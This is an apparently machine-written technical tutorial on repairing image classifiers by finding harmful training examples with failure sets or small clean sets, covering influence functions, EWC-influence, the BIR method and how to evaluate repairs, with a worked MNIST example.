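# Repairing a neural network by finding harmful training examples with a small clean set and keeping what is useful in them

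## Why a trained network may need repair, and the two steps of repairing it through its data

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable values, which a training procedure sets from examples. If some of the examples are faulty, the trained network can make mistakes even on inputs that are not faulty. Neural network repair means trying to fix such mistakes in an existing network while keeping what it does well. According to *PRUNE* (2025), a paper on making networks forget chosen data, researchers mostly do this by training the network further, changing some of its values directly, or attaching a patch to it.

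One can also repair a network through its training data, by finding the examples responsible for its mistakes and then undoing or correcting what the network learned from them. Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, framed repair as these two steps and treated the responsible examples as something to erase. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Retaining Beneficial Information from Detrimental Data for Neural Network Repair*, objected that erasing them can discard good data along with the bad. Tanno and colleagues experimented on image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes.

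### How training data shapes a classifier

An image classifier takes in the pixels of a picture and outputs a probability for each class. Its adjustable values are called parameters, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) compares to knobs on a machine. A training example is a picture together with a label that names its class. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network's output fits the label. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy loss, which for a single example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the labelled class. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

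Training lowers the average loss in small steps. The gradient of the loss lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew a little. Gradient descent moves each parameter the opposite way:

new θ = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Training is slow if the rate is too small, and can overshoot the minimum or diverge if it is too large (*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*, 2025). In practice each step uses only a batch of examples. Tanno and colleagues, for instance, use batches of 64 images and go through the data at most 100 times, stopping earlier if five passes bring no progress on images set aside for checking.

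Fine-tuning is training that starts from the parameters of an already trained network, often with different data or less of it. Much of the repair work is some form of fine-tuning. Researchers judge the result by test accuracy, the share of pictures the network classifies correctly in a set not used in training. The gap between training and test performance matters because a network can overfit, meaning that it keeps reducing its loss on the training examples by fitting their peculiarities, including errors, while its predictions on new pictures get worse.

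This procedure does not check whether labels are true, and a wrong label can produce a larger gradient than a right one. The network computes a raw score for each class before converting the scores to probabilities. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the labelled class's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the network gives that class. Suppose the network sees a clear picture of a 1 and gives probabilities of 0.95 to "1" and 0.03 to "7". The derivative has size 0.05 if the picture is labelled "1" and 0.97 if it is labelled "7", about nineteen times as much. One such mislabelled picture does little damage because the other pictures counteract it, but a few hundred among a few thousand can do much more.

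An invented case of about that size is easy to keep in mind throughout. It uses MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. Tanno and colleagues take 3,000 of its training images and set aside a tenth for checking, which leaves 2,700 to train on. Suppose that 432 of these have labels swapped between 1 and 7 or between 6 and 9. That is 16% of the training data, but only four digits are involved, so if the ten digits are about equally common, about 40% of the training images of those four are mislabelled.

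Suppose also that the base model, meaning the network as first trained on this mixture, correctly classifies 96% of the test images for the six unaffected digits and 62% for the four affected ones, or about 82% overall. The 96% is a rough estimate of what the network can achieve with so few images, so the swaps lower accuracy on the affected digits by about 34 points. A network that had learned only the majority label for each shape would score much higher than 62% on those digits, since most images of a 1, for example, are still labelled "1". The base model has therefore most likely fitted many of the wrong labels along with the right ones.

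### Three ways for an example to do harm

A harmful training example is one that worsens the network's predictions on the data it is meant for. The simplest kind is an example with a swapped label. Tanno and colleagues deliberately swap labels between classes that look alike, such as 1 and 7 in MNIST or cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. The network's mistakes on the test images then form a recognisable pattern, concentrated in those same classes.

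The results are quite different when the images are damaged but the labels are correct. Tanno and colleagues corrupted 30% of the training images in four of the ten classes, about 12% of the whole training set. For MNIST they replaced pixels with pure black or white, and for CIFAR-10 they added Gaussian noise. Removing every noisy image and retraining hardly reduced the failures, and their detection method mostly did not flag the noisy images. Many of the examples it ranked as most harmful were ambiguous images from the uncorrupted classes, including misshapen digits, close-ups of vehicles, and a 3 mislabeled as "5" in the original MNIST. They explain this partly by class balance. Noise leaves fewer usable images in the affected classes, so the other classes have too much weight, and removing some of their examples helps.

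This complicates the scoring of any detection method. The natural measures are precision (the share of flagged examples that are truly corrupted) and recall (the share of corrupted examples that the method flags). A method that ignores harmless noise scores poorly on both, even if it has flagged exactly the harmful examples. The two measures are most informative when the corrupted examples and the harmful ones are nearly the same, as with swapped labels. Even then the match is imperfect. On MNIST with planted label errors, removing about a thousand top-ranked images repaired the failures better than removing exactly the mislabelled ones.

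The third kind is adversarial images, which somebody has deliberately altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. Tanno and colleagues make theirs with the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and shifts every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss. They craft the images against separate "victim" networks trained on clean data, and label each image with the class that the victim predicts. A picture that looks like a plane to a person may therefore enter the training set labelled as a bird. Removing these images, unlike removing random noise, brought a large gain on the failures. But the training set again contained other influential examples, and most detection methods did better than simply removing everything corrupted.

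In all three cases, Tanno and colleagues planted the corruption themselves so that they would know which examples were bad and could check whether a detection method was right. However, planted errors may be unlike the ones people make.

The CIFAR-10N dataset contains real errors instead. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, built it by paying Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to relabel the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with three workers labeling each image. All three agreed on 60.27% of the images. About 18% of a single worker's labels are wrong, and taking the majority vote lowers the error rate to 9.03%. A "Worst" version, which uses a wrong label whenever at least one worker gave one, has an error rate of 40.21%.

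In synthetic noise, the chance of each wrong label usually depends only on the true class. Wei and colleagues found that human errors also depend on the picture. Workers confuse trucks with cars far more often than with anything else, and mistake animals mostly for other animals. Wei and colleagues also ran a range of existing training methods on both kinds of noise and found consistent differences in performance. The difference does not always appear. *LARP* (2025), a study of filtering data before training, found much the same behaviour on one worker's CIFAR-10N labels as on uniform random errors. Still, success on synthetic errors alone is weak evidence that a repair method will work in practice, so results on human errors deserve more weight.

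### Cause identification and treatment

Tanno and colleagues start with a deployed network that gets certain inputs wrong. The user collects some of these inputs, with their correct labels, into a failure set. Repair then takes two steps.

1. Cause identification: find the training examples that contributed most to the failures.
2. Treatment: adapt the network so that it predicts correctly on the failure set, while keeping its performance on everything else.

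They compare the second step to medical treatment, which should cure the complaint and leave the healthy parts alone. The cure should also work on future cases of the same type, and ideally require only a handful of collected failures. They try to remove the effect of the examples flagged as harmful in the first step, turning the network into the one that training would have produced without them.

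Tanno and colleagues give two reasons, one for each step, against the obvious way to get such a network, which is to delete the flagged examples and train again from scratch. The first is the amount of training needed to identify the harmful examples. To know for certain whether a group of examples caused the failures, one would have to train a new network without that group and see whether the failures went away. Testing the 2,700 images of the digit example one at a time takes 2,700 trainings, and testing every possible group is infeasible because the number of groups has more than 800 digits. They instead train the existing network a little further on the failures and see which training examples it then predicts worse.

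The second reason against retraining from scratch concerns the treatment step, where one retraining would be enough and computing time matters less (for a small network and 2,700 digits it is trivial). Training starts from random parameter values and takes the examples in random order, so a second run can produce a very different network. The new network may lack good properties of the old one, and it may bear little relation to the model in which the harmful examples were found. This is a sensible worry for anyone who has spent months checking a particular model, but Tanno and colleagues argue for it more than they test it. They track only accuracy on the test images that the original network classified correctly, which is a narrow measure of "good properties".

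An alternative to repairing a network through its training data is to fine-tune it on the failures. Tanno and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment. It fixed more of the unseen failures than fine-tuning without the flagged examples did, but accuracy on the remaining test images was lower, by 6% on MNIST and 21% on CIFAR-10. Combining the two approaches gave the best balance.

The method assumes that the training data is still available and that the network's failures come from that data. The first step scores every training example, and the second works on either the flagged examples or the rest, so neither is possible for someone who has downloaded a trained network without its data. Tanno and colleagues acknowledge that a network may also fail because its architecture does not suit the task or because optimisation got stuck at a poor solution, but they leave those cases aside.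 In the digit example, most of the damage comes from the data by construction. Some of it probably does not, because the base model also gets about 4% of the unaffected digits wrong, and correcting the swapped labels is not guaranteed to fix those errors.

### When flagged examples are worth keeping

Huang and colleagues keep the two steps but carry them out differently. Instead of a failure set, they use a clean set, which is a small number of trusted, correctly labelled examples from the target distribution, held back from training. Their main objection, which has two parts, is to repairing the network by removing harmful examples.

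The first is that detection is imperfect, so a flagged example may be benign, meaning that it does not harm the network's predictions. Suppose a method run on the digit example catches all 432 swapped images but also flags one in ten of the 2,268 correctly labelled ones. About 227 of its 659 flagged images, roughly a third, would then be correctly labelled, and removal would erase what the network learned from them too. With a weaker detector, or with fewer corrupted examples to find, the benign ones can easily be the majority.

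Even when detection is perfect, removing corrupted examples can discard useful information, because an example is seldom corrupted in every part. In the digit example, the picture of a 1 labeled "7" is still a good picture of a 1, and the network could use it, with only 2,700 images to learn from. Removing the example for its wrong label also discards the picture. When the input is damaged instead, removal discards a correct label along with the poor picture.

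Huang and colleagues therefore try to separate the useful content of a flagged example from the harmful content and train on the useful part. Their method, Beneficial Information Retaining (BIR), does this by alignment, which changes the example's input and label until the example fits the distribution of the clean data. BIR should have its largest advantage over removal when detection is hard and many flagged examples are benign. They report that in such cases BIR improved the network, while the removal methods made it worse.

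## Setting aside clean data for detection and for testing

BIR needs a clean set to find the harmful examples, and checking the repaired network takes more trusted data. Using the same few hundred images for both usually makes a repair look better than it is, although it saves work because somebody has to check each trusted label.

### Scoring, choosing settings and testing

Trusted data has three uses in a repair. The method scores the training examples by comparing them with some of this data. The user needs some to choose settings, such as how long to train and how many examples to flag. The rest is for the final test, and nobody should look at results on it until the repair is finished.

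Suppose the owner of the digit classifier has 1,300 trusted images and uses 300 for scoring, 200 for choosing settings and 800 for the test. BIR also trains the network on the 300 scoring images. The network can overfit to them, so its accuracy on them is a poor measure of its accuracy on new digits and doesn't help in deciding when to stop training.

Testing on the 200 images used to choose settings is a subtler mistake, since the network never trains on them. The score is still biased upward, because the setting that scores best on those images probably does so partly by chance. At 90% accuracy, the standard error of a score on 200 images is about 2 points. If twenty settings were equally good and the errors in their scores were independent, the best score would be about 4 points too high on average. In practice the errors are correlated because every setting is scored on the same images,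 so the bias is smaller, but it can still be as large as the difference between two repair methods.

Published work has this problem too. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) notes that some methods use part of the test data for the repair itself, or use the test set in place of a separate validation set (a set for choosing settings). The study's own comparison of 16 approaches divides the data four ways. For CIFAR-10, it uses 45,000 images for training, 5,000 for choosing the best repaired network, 5,000 for the repair and 5,000 for the final test.

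They take the validation images from the training data, but in data-based repair some of those labels are wrong. If the validation images in the digit example also had 16% of their labels swapped, a perfect network would score only 84% on them. Random swaps like these mostly make the comparison between settings noisier. Human errors are worse, because a network that has learned the annotators' confusions can outscore one that has not. The validation images should therefore have trusted labels.

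Tanno and colleagues split the test set by whether the base model classifies each image correctly. Half of the misclassified images form a query set for finding harmful training examples, and the other half are held out to test whether the repair carries over to new cases. The correctly classified images form a "remaining set", on which accuracy starts at 100% and can only fall. During scoring, they use a tenth of the query set to decide when to stop training. They choose settings for their detection methods by accuracy on the failure set after treatment. If that set included the held-out half, the results on that half are slightly too good, though probably for every method they compared.

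### Scoring with failures or with the whole clean set

Tanno and colleagues use the query failures only to identify harmful examples, and stress that they do not train the repaired network on those failures. BIR scores examples against the whole clean set, most of which the base model may already classify correctly, and then also trains on that set.

Detection should need far fewer clean images if it scores training examples using only the images the network misclassifies. Of 300 random clean digits, the base model in the example would misclassify about 53. The other 247 mostly have small losses, so training on them changes the parameters little. Tanno and colleagues found that a small set of failures is enough. They cut the MNIST query set to 5% of its original size, or about 20 failures. With each detection method, removing the examples it flagged still repaired the held-out failures better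 than removing exactly the planted label errors.

As the query set shrank, accuracy on the remaining set dropped more than any other measure. It dropped more for the paper's own method than for competing methods, though it stayed at least as high as theirs. This is to be expected, because a set of failures contains no examples of what the network already does well, so it provides no evidence against flagging a training example that supports correct predictions elsewhere.

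Finding 20 failures can also require labelling far more than 20 images. If 20 is 5% of the query set, the full query set had about 400 images, and the base model failed on about 800 of the 10,000 test images. At that rate, someone labelling random images would need about 250 to find 20 failures, which is about the size of BIR's MNIST clean sets. Collecting failures would take less labelling only if they turned up in some other way, such as through user reports.

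BIR's results are harder to interpret because it uses the clean set both to find harmful examples and to train the network. A pure removal method never trains on those trusted images, so some of BIR's advantage may come from them. A fair comparison includes the base model fine-tuned on the clean set alone.

### How many clean images are enough

Huang and colleagues varied the size of the clean set on MNIST with label errors. They measured detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted example scores higher than a randomly chosen uncorrupted one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

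| Clean images | Share of training set | Detection AUC | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.1% | 0.76 | 83.67% |
| 100 | 3.7% | 0.98 | 92.82% |
| 200 | 7.4% | 0.99 | 95.24% |
| 300 | 11.1% | 0.99 | 95.60% |

In the digit example, an AUC of 0.76 means that about 544 of the 2,268 correct images rank above the average swapped image. At an AUC of 0.98, about 45 do. Thirty images are only three per digit if the digits are evenly represented, and the ranking is already very good at ten per digit.

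Accuracy continues to rise after that, by 2.42 points from 100 to 200 images, although AUC rises by only 0.01. The additional images may help the repair directly, since BIR trains on them. The small AUC gain may also matter, because it means the share of wrongly ordered pairs falls from 2% to 1%. The table is not enough to tell these explanations apart. The last 0.36 points could easily be chance, since an accuracy near 95% has a standard error of about 0.2 points even on all 10,000 MNIST test images.

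Huang and colleagues varied the size of the clean set only on MNIST, where the largest was 11% of the training data, so these numbers don't establish a general rule. For their CIFAR-10 tests they used 1,000 clean images against 45,000 training images, or 2.2%. That is a smaller share but more images per class (100 if the classes are balanced, against 30 for MNIST), and photographs of cats vary far more than handwritten sevens. The MNIST results therefore don't show whether 1,000 images are more than enough or barely enough for CIFAR-10. Computing AUC requires knowing which examples are corrupted, so the owner of a real dataset cannot use it to check whether the clean set is big enough.

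### Errors in the clean set

Wrong labels in the clean set make detection less accurate. BIR flags a training example if its loss rises when the network trains further on the clean set. Suppose the clean set contains a 1 labelled "7". Training on it makes the network fit similar mislabelled images better, so their loss rises less, or even falls, and BIR is less likely to flag them. The loss on correctly labelled 1s may also rise, causing BIR to flag them by mistake.

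The figures on how much contamination a method can tolerate come from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful training examples. Often the attacker creates a backdoor by adding a small mark to some training images so that the network learns to associate the mark with a class the attacker chooses. *SAGE* (2026) cites an earlier study of five defences that compare training data with a supposedly clean set. Their performance collapsed when less than 1% of that set was poisoned. One poisoned image among 100 made a detector that relies on image frequencies do worse than random guessing. None of these defences is BIR, and poisoned images are designed to mislead, whereas ordinary label errors are accidental, so the figures are probably too pessimistic for such errors.

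Ordinary labelling, however, produces far more errors than a 1% target allows. At the error rates that Wei and colleagues measured for CIFAR-10N, 300 images labelled by one worker would include about 54 wrong labels, and a majority vote of three would still leave about 27. Keeping only images on which all three agree would help, but it would also favour easy images. If the same people label both the training data and the clean set, they are likely to make the same mistakes in both, and comparing the two would not reveal those mistakes.

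*How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) proposes Meta-Sift, which instead picks a clean set out of the corrupted data automatically. It relies on the observation that a network trained only on clean data has a large loss on poisoned examples, however the attacker made them. The method needs only two passes through the data, which takes minutes, and can pick out a clean subset of about 5% of the dataset with high confidence. Selecting a larger subset lowers the precision. Existing defences worked at least as well with these subsets as with randomly chosen clean data.

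Defences that need clean data also typically assume five per cent, according to *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025). In the digit example that would be 135 images, which is enough for good detection on Huang and colleagues' figures. But the examples that a sifting method selects with the most confidence may well be the most typical ones.

*Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) selects a few examples from each class by a very strict standard, then expands them into a larger clean subset. This at least guarantees that every class is represented. The selection rule assumes that poisoned examples are a minority within each class. The digit example satisfies this assumption, but only narrowly, since about 40% of the labels in the affected classes are wrong.

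*Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) requires a good defence to work without a clean set, because a clean set has to be vetted by hand. *SAGE* favours keeping some trusted data, because defences with no verified examples tend to discard large amounts of clean data to catch the poison. It proposes a small set in which a person has marked each example as clean or poisoned, and uses both kinds. This seems sensible for label errors too, since anyone who checks 300 candidates from the training data will find mislabelled ones, which can then serve as known bad examples for testing a detector.

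### Groups that the clean set misses

A clean set with perfect labels can still be a poor sample, because it may leave out a rare group. If a group makes up a share q of the data, a random sample of n images contains none of it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. If 1% of digits are sevens with a bar through the stem, the probability of having no barred sevens is 74% with 30 images, 37% with 100 and 5% with 300.

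The training set has about 27 barred sevens. If the clean set has none, further training on the clean set may make the network fit barred sevens less well, and BIR may then flag them even though their labels are right. Removing them would leave the network with no barred sevens to learn from. Alignment might do little better, since the clean set has no barred sevens to align them with.

The test may not reveal the damage, because test images from the same source as the clean set can lack the same group. Even when the group is present, 800 test images would include only about eight barred sevens, too few to measure accuracy on them reliably. The remedy is to collect extra examples of every group known to matter and report accuracy on each separately. For unknown groups, failures reported from actual use are probably the best protection, because they come from the inputs the network receives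 in practice.

### Judging a finished repair

Tests of a repair should report accuracy separately for affected and unaffected classes, because overall accuracy can hide a bad repair. Suppose a repair of the digit classifier raises accuracy on the four affected digits from 62% to 86% but lowers it on the other six from 96% to 92%. Overall accuracy rises from about 82% to about 90%, even though the error rate on those six digits has doubled.

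Testing on held-out failures shows whether the repair works beyond the cases used to find the harmful examples. The base model gets all of these failures wrong by definition, so almost any change to the network will fix a few. As a control, Tanno and colleagues also removed training examples at random, and their detection methods did better than random removal.

You and colleagues measure both sides of the change. The repair rate is the share of the original failures that the repaired network gets right. (Their printed formula divides by all test images, but their rates of over 70% for a network with 2.1% errors only make sense as a share of failures.) The negative flip rate is the share of all test images that were right before and wrong after. The two determine the change in accuracy:

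change in accuracy = error rate before repair × repair rate − negative flip rate

Apricot, one of the 16 approaches, fixed just over 70% of the failures on MNIST and had a negative flip rate of 0.39%. The formula gives 2.1 × 0.7 − 0.39, or about 1.1 points, close to the 1.18% relative gain that You et al. report.

They tried the approaches on five image datasets, three times each. Only 11 of 63 combinations of approach and dataset fixed more than 5% of the failures without lowering accuracy. Ten of those 11 used approaches that retrain or fine-tune the whole network. These approaches fixed 14.82% of failures on average, against 7.32% for those that adjust selected neurons and 5.99% for those that repair particular layers. They also had the highest average negative flip rate, at 1.94%. At one extreme, Editable Training fixed 36.49% of failures but broke 12.39% of test images. At the other,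 GenMuNN broke almost nothing but fixed no failures on four of the five datasets.

Results also got worse as networks got larger. Apricot's repair rate fell to 2.62% on a variant of CIFAR-10 with a bigger network. Apricot also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

These numbers are more useful for deciding how to test BIR than for judging it. The study by You and colleagues started from ordinary networks without planted corruption, and its 16 approaches included neither BIR nor Tanno and colleagues' method. An ordinary MNIST network with a 2.1% error rate has little room to improve. Fixing a fifth of its errors adds 0.42 percentage points of accuracy, and misclassifying one in 230 of the images it previously got right cancels that gain. The network in the digit example has far more room to improve because it misclassifies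 nearly 18% of images.

Some users find any regression unacceptable, meaning any case that the network got right before a repair and wrong after it. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt at Fujitsu to repair a network without regressions. The team had 10,186 car images, split into training, validation, repair and test data, and a network that sorted them into seven classes. Their method searches for new values for only a small number of parameters, rewarding each repaired case and penalising each regression.

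They distinguish two standards. The weaker is that overall accuracy must not fall, and the stricter is that no individual image of the kind under repair may go from right to wrong. They met only the weaker standard for partly hidden cars. They met both for front and back views, but accuracy improved little. It improved even less when they made those views rare in training and common later, as might happen when conditions change after deployment. When they required no regressions on either training or test data, the number of repairs fell to about 0 or 1.

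Even this may overstate how well the method works, because Nakagawa and colleagues tried 66 settings by hand, with ten runs each, and highlight those with the fewest regressions on the test data. And if none of 1,000 correctly classified test images becomes misclassified, the true regression rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence).

The search uses correctly classified images to guard against regressions, but when Nakagawa and colleagues doubled the number of these images from 500 to 1,000, regressions increased. They explain that the penalty depends on the share of those images that stay correct, so each regression counted half as much. The reward for repairs has a similar weakness. It counts every repaired case equally, which favours easy or common cases, and they point out that rare or difficult ones may matter more to the user.

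Finally, one run is not enough to evaluate a method. On MNIST, DeepRepair, another of the 16 approaches, fixed 22.54% of the failures on average, with a standard deviation of 5.18 points over three runs. The test set contained only about 105 failures, so DeepRepair fixed about 24 images on average, with a standard deviation of about five. Tanno and colleagues ran their detection experiments five times. If a method depends on a small clean set, it makes sense to change both the clean set and the random seed for each run, since with 30 images the choice of images may affect the results more than anything else.

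## Scoring training examples against the clean set

Each training example's score estimates how much the example has worsened the network's predictions on the clean set. Leave-one-out retraining, the most direct method, trains a new network without the example and checks whether its loss on the clean set is lower.

Retraining the network without each of 45,000 CIFAR-10 images in turn would take more than 300 days, even at ten minutes per run. Leaving out one image usually changes a network less than a different random start does, so each image would need many runs, with the results averaged. The practical methods all use an already trained network to estimate the effect of leaving out an image.

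### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a classic technique from robust statistics to modern networks. They use calculus to find the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight in the training loss, rather than removing the example and retraining. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) reviews the derivation, which goes as follows.

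1. Let R(θ) be the average loss over the n training examples, and let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise it. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so ∇R(θ̂) = 0.
2. Give one training example z a small extra weight ε, so that training now minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ). The minimum moves to θ̂ + Δ, where ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.
3. For a small move, ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) ≈ HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Ignoring products of small terms leaves HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, so Δ = −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
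4. The move changes the loss on a trusted example t by about ∇L(t, θ̂)ᵀΔ. Dividing by ε gives the influence of z on t:

influence(z, t) = −∇L(t, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

A positive value means more weight on z would raise the loss on t, so z is harmful to that prediction. Removing z is the same as setting ε = −1/n, which should lower the loss on t by about influence(z, t)/n.

Without H⁻¹, the formula would just be minus the dot product of two gradients, which is positive when the parameter changes that reduce the loss on z increase the loss on t. The inverse Hessian gives more weight to directions in which the training loss is nearly flat, because a small push along them moves the minimum a long way. Swapping z and t leaves the value unchanged, so to first order one can measure either how learning z affects the clean data or how learning the clean data affects z.

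The main practical difficulty is the size of the Hessian, which has one row and one column for every parameter. Tanno and colleagues' small MNIST network has about 66,000 parameters, so its Hessian has about 4.3 billion entries. At four bytes each, they would take up 17 gigabytes of memory, more than the 12 gigabytes on the graphics card Tanno and colleagues used. The 50-layer network they used on CIFAR-10 has roughly 24 million parameters, and its Hessian would take up more than 2,000 terabytes.

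Koh and Liang avoid storing the Hessian, H, by using only gradients and products of H with a vector, which a program can compute directly. One such algorithm, LiSSA, starts with the gradient on the trusted example and repeatedly corrects it until the result approaches H⁻¹ times the original gradient. Each correction takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and Zhu and Cangelosi note that an accurate answer often requires thousands of corrections. A newer method, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and approximates its curvature with two much smaller matrices, which take little computation to invert.

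The derivation also assumes that training has reached a unique minimum. Real training usually stops early, on a loss surface with many dips and ridges. The Hessian may then have directions of zero or negative curvature, in which case its inverse does not exist or is meaningless. Practitioners usually substitute a related matrix that never has negative curvature and add a small constant λ to its diagonal. This makes the inverse stable, but the scores then depend on the choice of λ. Koh and Liang acknowledge that the theory does not hold for such networks, but argue from experiments that the approximate scores remain useful for tasks such as finding errors in a dataset.

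Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, drop the assumption that training reached a minimum. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training procedure, takes one small step per batch. Their method, SGD-influence, retraces those steps using the intermediate versions of the network. Whenever a batch contained a given example, that example contributed a small part of the step, and the method estimates how later steps would have enlarged or shrunk that part by the end of training. This reflects more faithfully how networks learn, but it is slow and requires a record of the training run that few people keep. Hara and colleagues improved networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by removing the examples the method ranked as most harmful.

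### One update for every training example

Tanno and colleagues derive a cheaper score from Bayesian statistics. They treat the parameters as uncertain. After training on data D, a posterior distribution p(θ | D) gives a probability to every possible setting of the parameters, and the network's prediction is an average over those settings. Let F be the set of failures and C any subset of the training data. Their measure of how far C is to blame is a log ratio:

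r(C) = log p(F | D without C) − log p(F | D)

It is positive if the network would have given the correct labels of the failures a higher probability had C been absent from training.

Calculating r(C) from this definition would require a new posterior for every subset. Tanno and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the examples are independent once the parameters are fixed. The probability of the whole training set is then a product with one factor per example, so removing C just means dividing by p(C | θ). Putting this into Bayes' rule and rearranging gives

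r(C) = log E₊[1/p(C | θ)] − log E₀[1/p(C | θ)]

Here E₀ is an average over the original posterior, and E₊ is an average over the posterior after the network has also learned the failures. This step is exact. Neither posterior depends on C, so one update on the failures is enough to evaluate every possible subset. This justifies teaching the network the failures and checking whether its predictions on C get worse, instead of removing C. The influence function is symmetric for the same reason.

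There are still far too many subsets to try. Tanno and colleagues therefore replace log E[1/p(C | θ)] with the first term of its Taylor expansion, −E[log p(C | θ)]. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so r(C) becomes a sum of separate scores, one for each example z in C:

score(z) = E₀[log p(z | θ)] − E₊[log p(z | θ)]

Cross-entropy loss is −log p, so the score is the example's average loss after the update minus its average loss before it. Scoring every example once and taking the top K gives the K examples that together have the largest approximate r(C).

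Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a neural network, so in practice Tanno and colleagues replace each posterior with a single setting of the parameters. The base model θ̂ serves as the original one. For the update they use Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC), a method from continual learning, the study of how to teach a network new tasks without making it forget old ones. It searches for the parameters θ that maximise

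log p(F | θ) − (N/2)(θ − θ̂)ᵀ J (θ − θ̂)

where N is the number of training examples and J is the Fisher information matrix, an estimate from gradients of how strongly the network's predictions depend on its parameters. The first term rewards fitting the failures. The second is a penalty for moving away from the base model, and it is steep for parameters that matter to the training data and mild for the others. To save memory, they keep only the diagonal of J, which leaves one stiffness value per parameter. An example's EWC-influence is its loss under the updated parameters minus its loss under the base model. (With the sign of the first term reversed and C in place of F, the same objective serves to erase examples from the network.)

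The older influence function turns out to be a shortened version of this. Suppose one takes a single step instead of training to the optimum:

θ₊ = θ̂ − γJ⁻¹∇L(F, θ̂)

This is a natural-gradient step, which is a gradient descent step rescaled by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, with step size γ. To first order, it changes the loss on z by ∇L(z, θ̂)ᵀ(θ₊ − θ̂) = −γ∇L(z, θ̂)ᵀJ⁻¹∇L(F, θ̂). With γ = 1 and a single failure, this is Koh and Liang's formula with J in place of the Hessian. The two have the same sign under the definitions above, since a positive value marks a harmful example in both, although Tanno and colleagues write that the signs are opposite.

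Tanno and colleagues argue that EWC-influence should be the more accurate score because it continues to the optimum, whereas linear influence stops after one step. This is reasonable, although keeping only the diagonal of J tends to reduce its accuracy, since it ignores every interaction between parameters. Their experiments favour EWC-influence overall. With planted label errors, it placed more of the mislabelled images near the top of its ranking than linear influence or SGD-influence did. It was also fast, and the table gives the seconds each method took on one graphics card to find the causes of failure in data with label errors.

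| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear influence, by stochastic approximation | 16.4 | 1,322.4 |
| Linear influence, by gradient descent | 11.2 | 996.2 |
| SGD-influence | 185.1 | 8,301.1 |
| EWC-influence | 9.8 | 496.3 |

EWC-influence is not consistently faster than linear influence on MNIST. With adversarial images, for instance, it took 14.5 seconds, while the faster version of linear influence took 10.0. On CIFAR-10, EWC-influence was about twice as fast for every type of corruption. It scored the whole CIFAR-10 training set in about eight minutes, so scoring time is no longer a serious obstacle at this scale.

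### The loss-change score

BIR uses the same difference in loss but trains on the clean set instead of a set of failures. If θ₀ stands for the base model and θ_c for the clean-updated model, the score of a training example z is

loss-change score(z) = L(z, θ_c) − L(z, θ₀)

A conflicting example gets a positive score because training on the clean set raises its loss. One step of this training moves the parameters by −η∇L(clean), so the loss on a training example z changes by about −η∇L(z)ᵀ∇L(clean). The loss falls if the two gradients point in similar directions, because z and the clean data require similar changes to the network, and rises if they point in opposite directions.

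In the digit example, suppose a picture of a 1 is labeled "7", and the base model has partly learned the error and gives "7" a probability of 0.6. Training on clean 1s raises the probability of "1" for pictures that look like 1s. Because the probabilities must add up to one, the probability of "7" falls, say to 0.2. The loss on this example rises from 0.51 to 1.61, which gives it a score of +1.10. For a similar picture with the correct label, the probability of "1" might rise from 0.7 to 0.9. Its loss would then fall from 0.36 to 0.11, for a score of −0.25. A clear picture of a 0 would score close to zero, since the network already classified it confidently and still does.

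Each example's score is the difference between its loss before and after the update. Flagging the examples with the highest loss under the base model would be simpler but less reliable. The base model has probably memorised many of the wrong labels, which gives those examples a low loss, and an odd but correctly labelled digit can have a high loss just because it is hard to read. Taking the difference removes much of this problem. For example, if a smudged 4 has a loss of 2.3 both before and after the update, its score is zero.

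A task with one parameter gives an idea of how large the scores are. Suppose the training data consists of 900 target points, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0, and 100 harmful points, drawn from one with mean 2. Both distributions have variance 1. The model is a single number θ, an estimate of the target mean, and its loss on a point x is (x − θ)². The best fit is the average of the data, which is about 0.2 because the harmful points pull it upwards. Adding 100 clean points with mean 0 and fitting again gives 200/1,100, or about 0.182. The score of a point x is then

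(x − 0.182)² − (x − 0.2)² ≈ 0.036x − 0.007

The score increases linearly with x, so each group's average score equals the score at its mean x, which is about −0.007 for the target points and +0.066 for the harmful ones. The averages differ even though the update moved the estimate by less than a tenth of its error. Individual scores vary widely around these averages.

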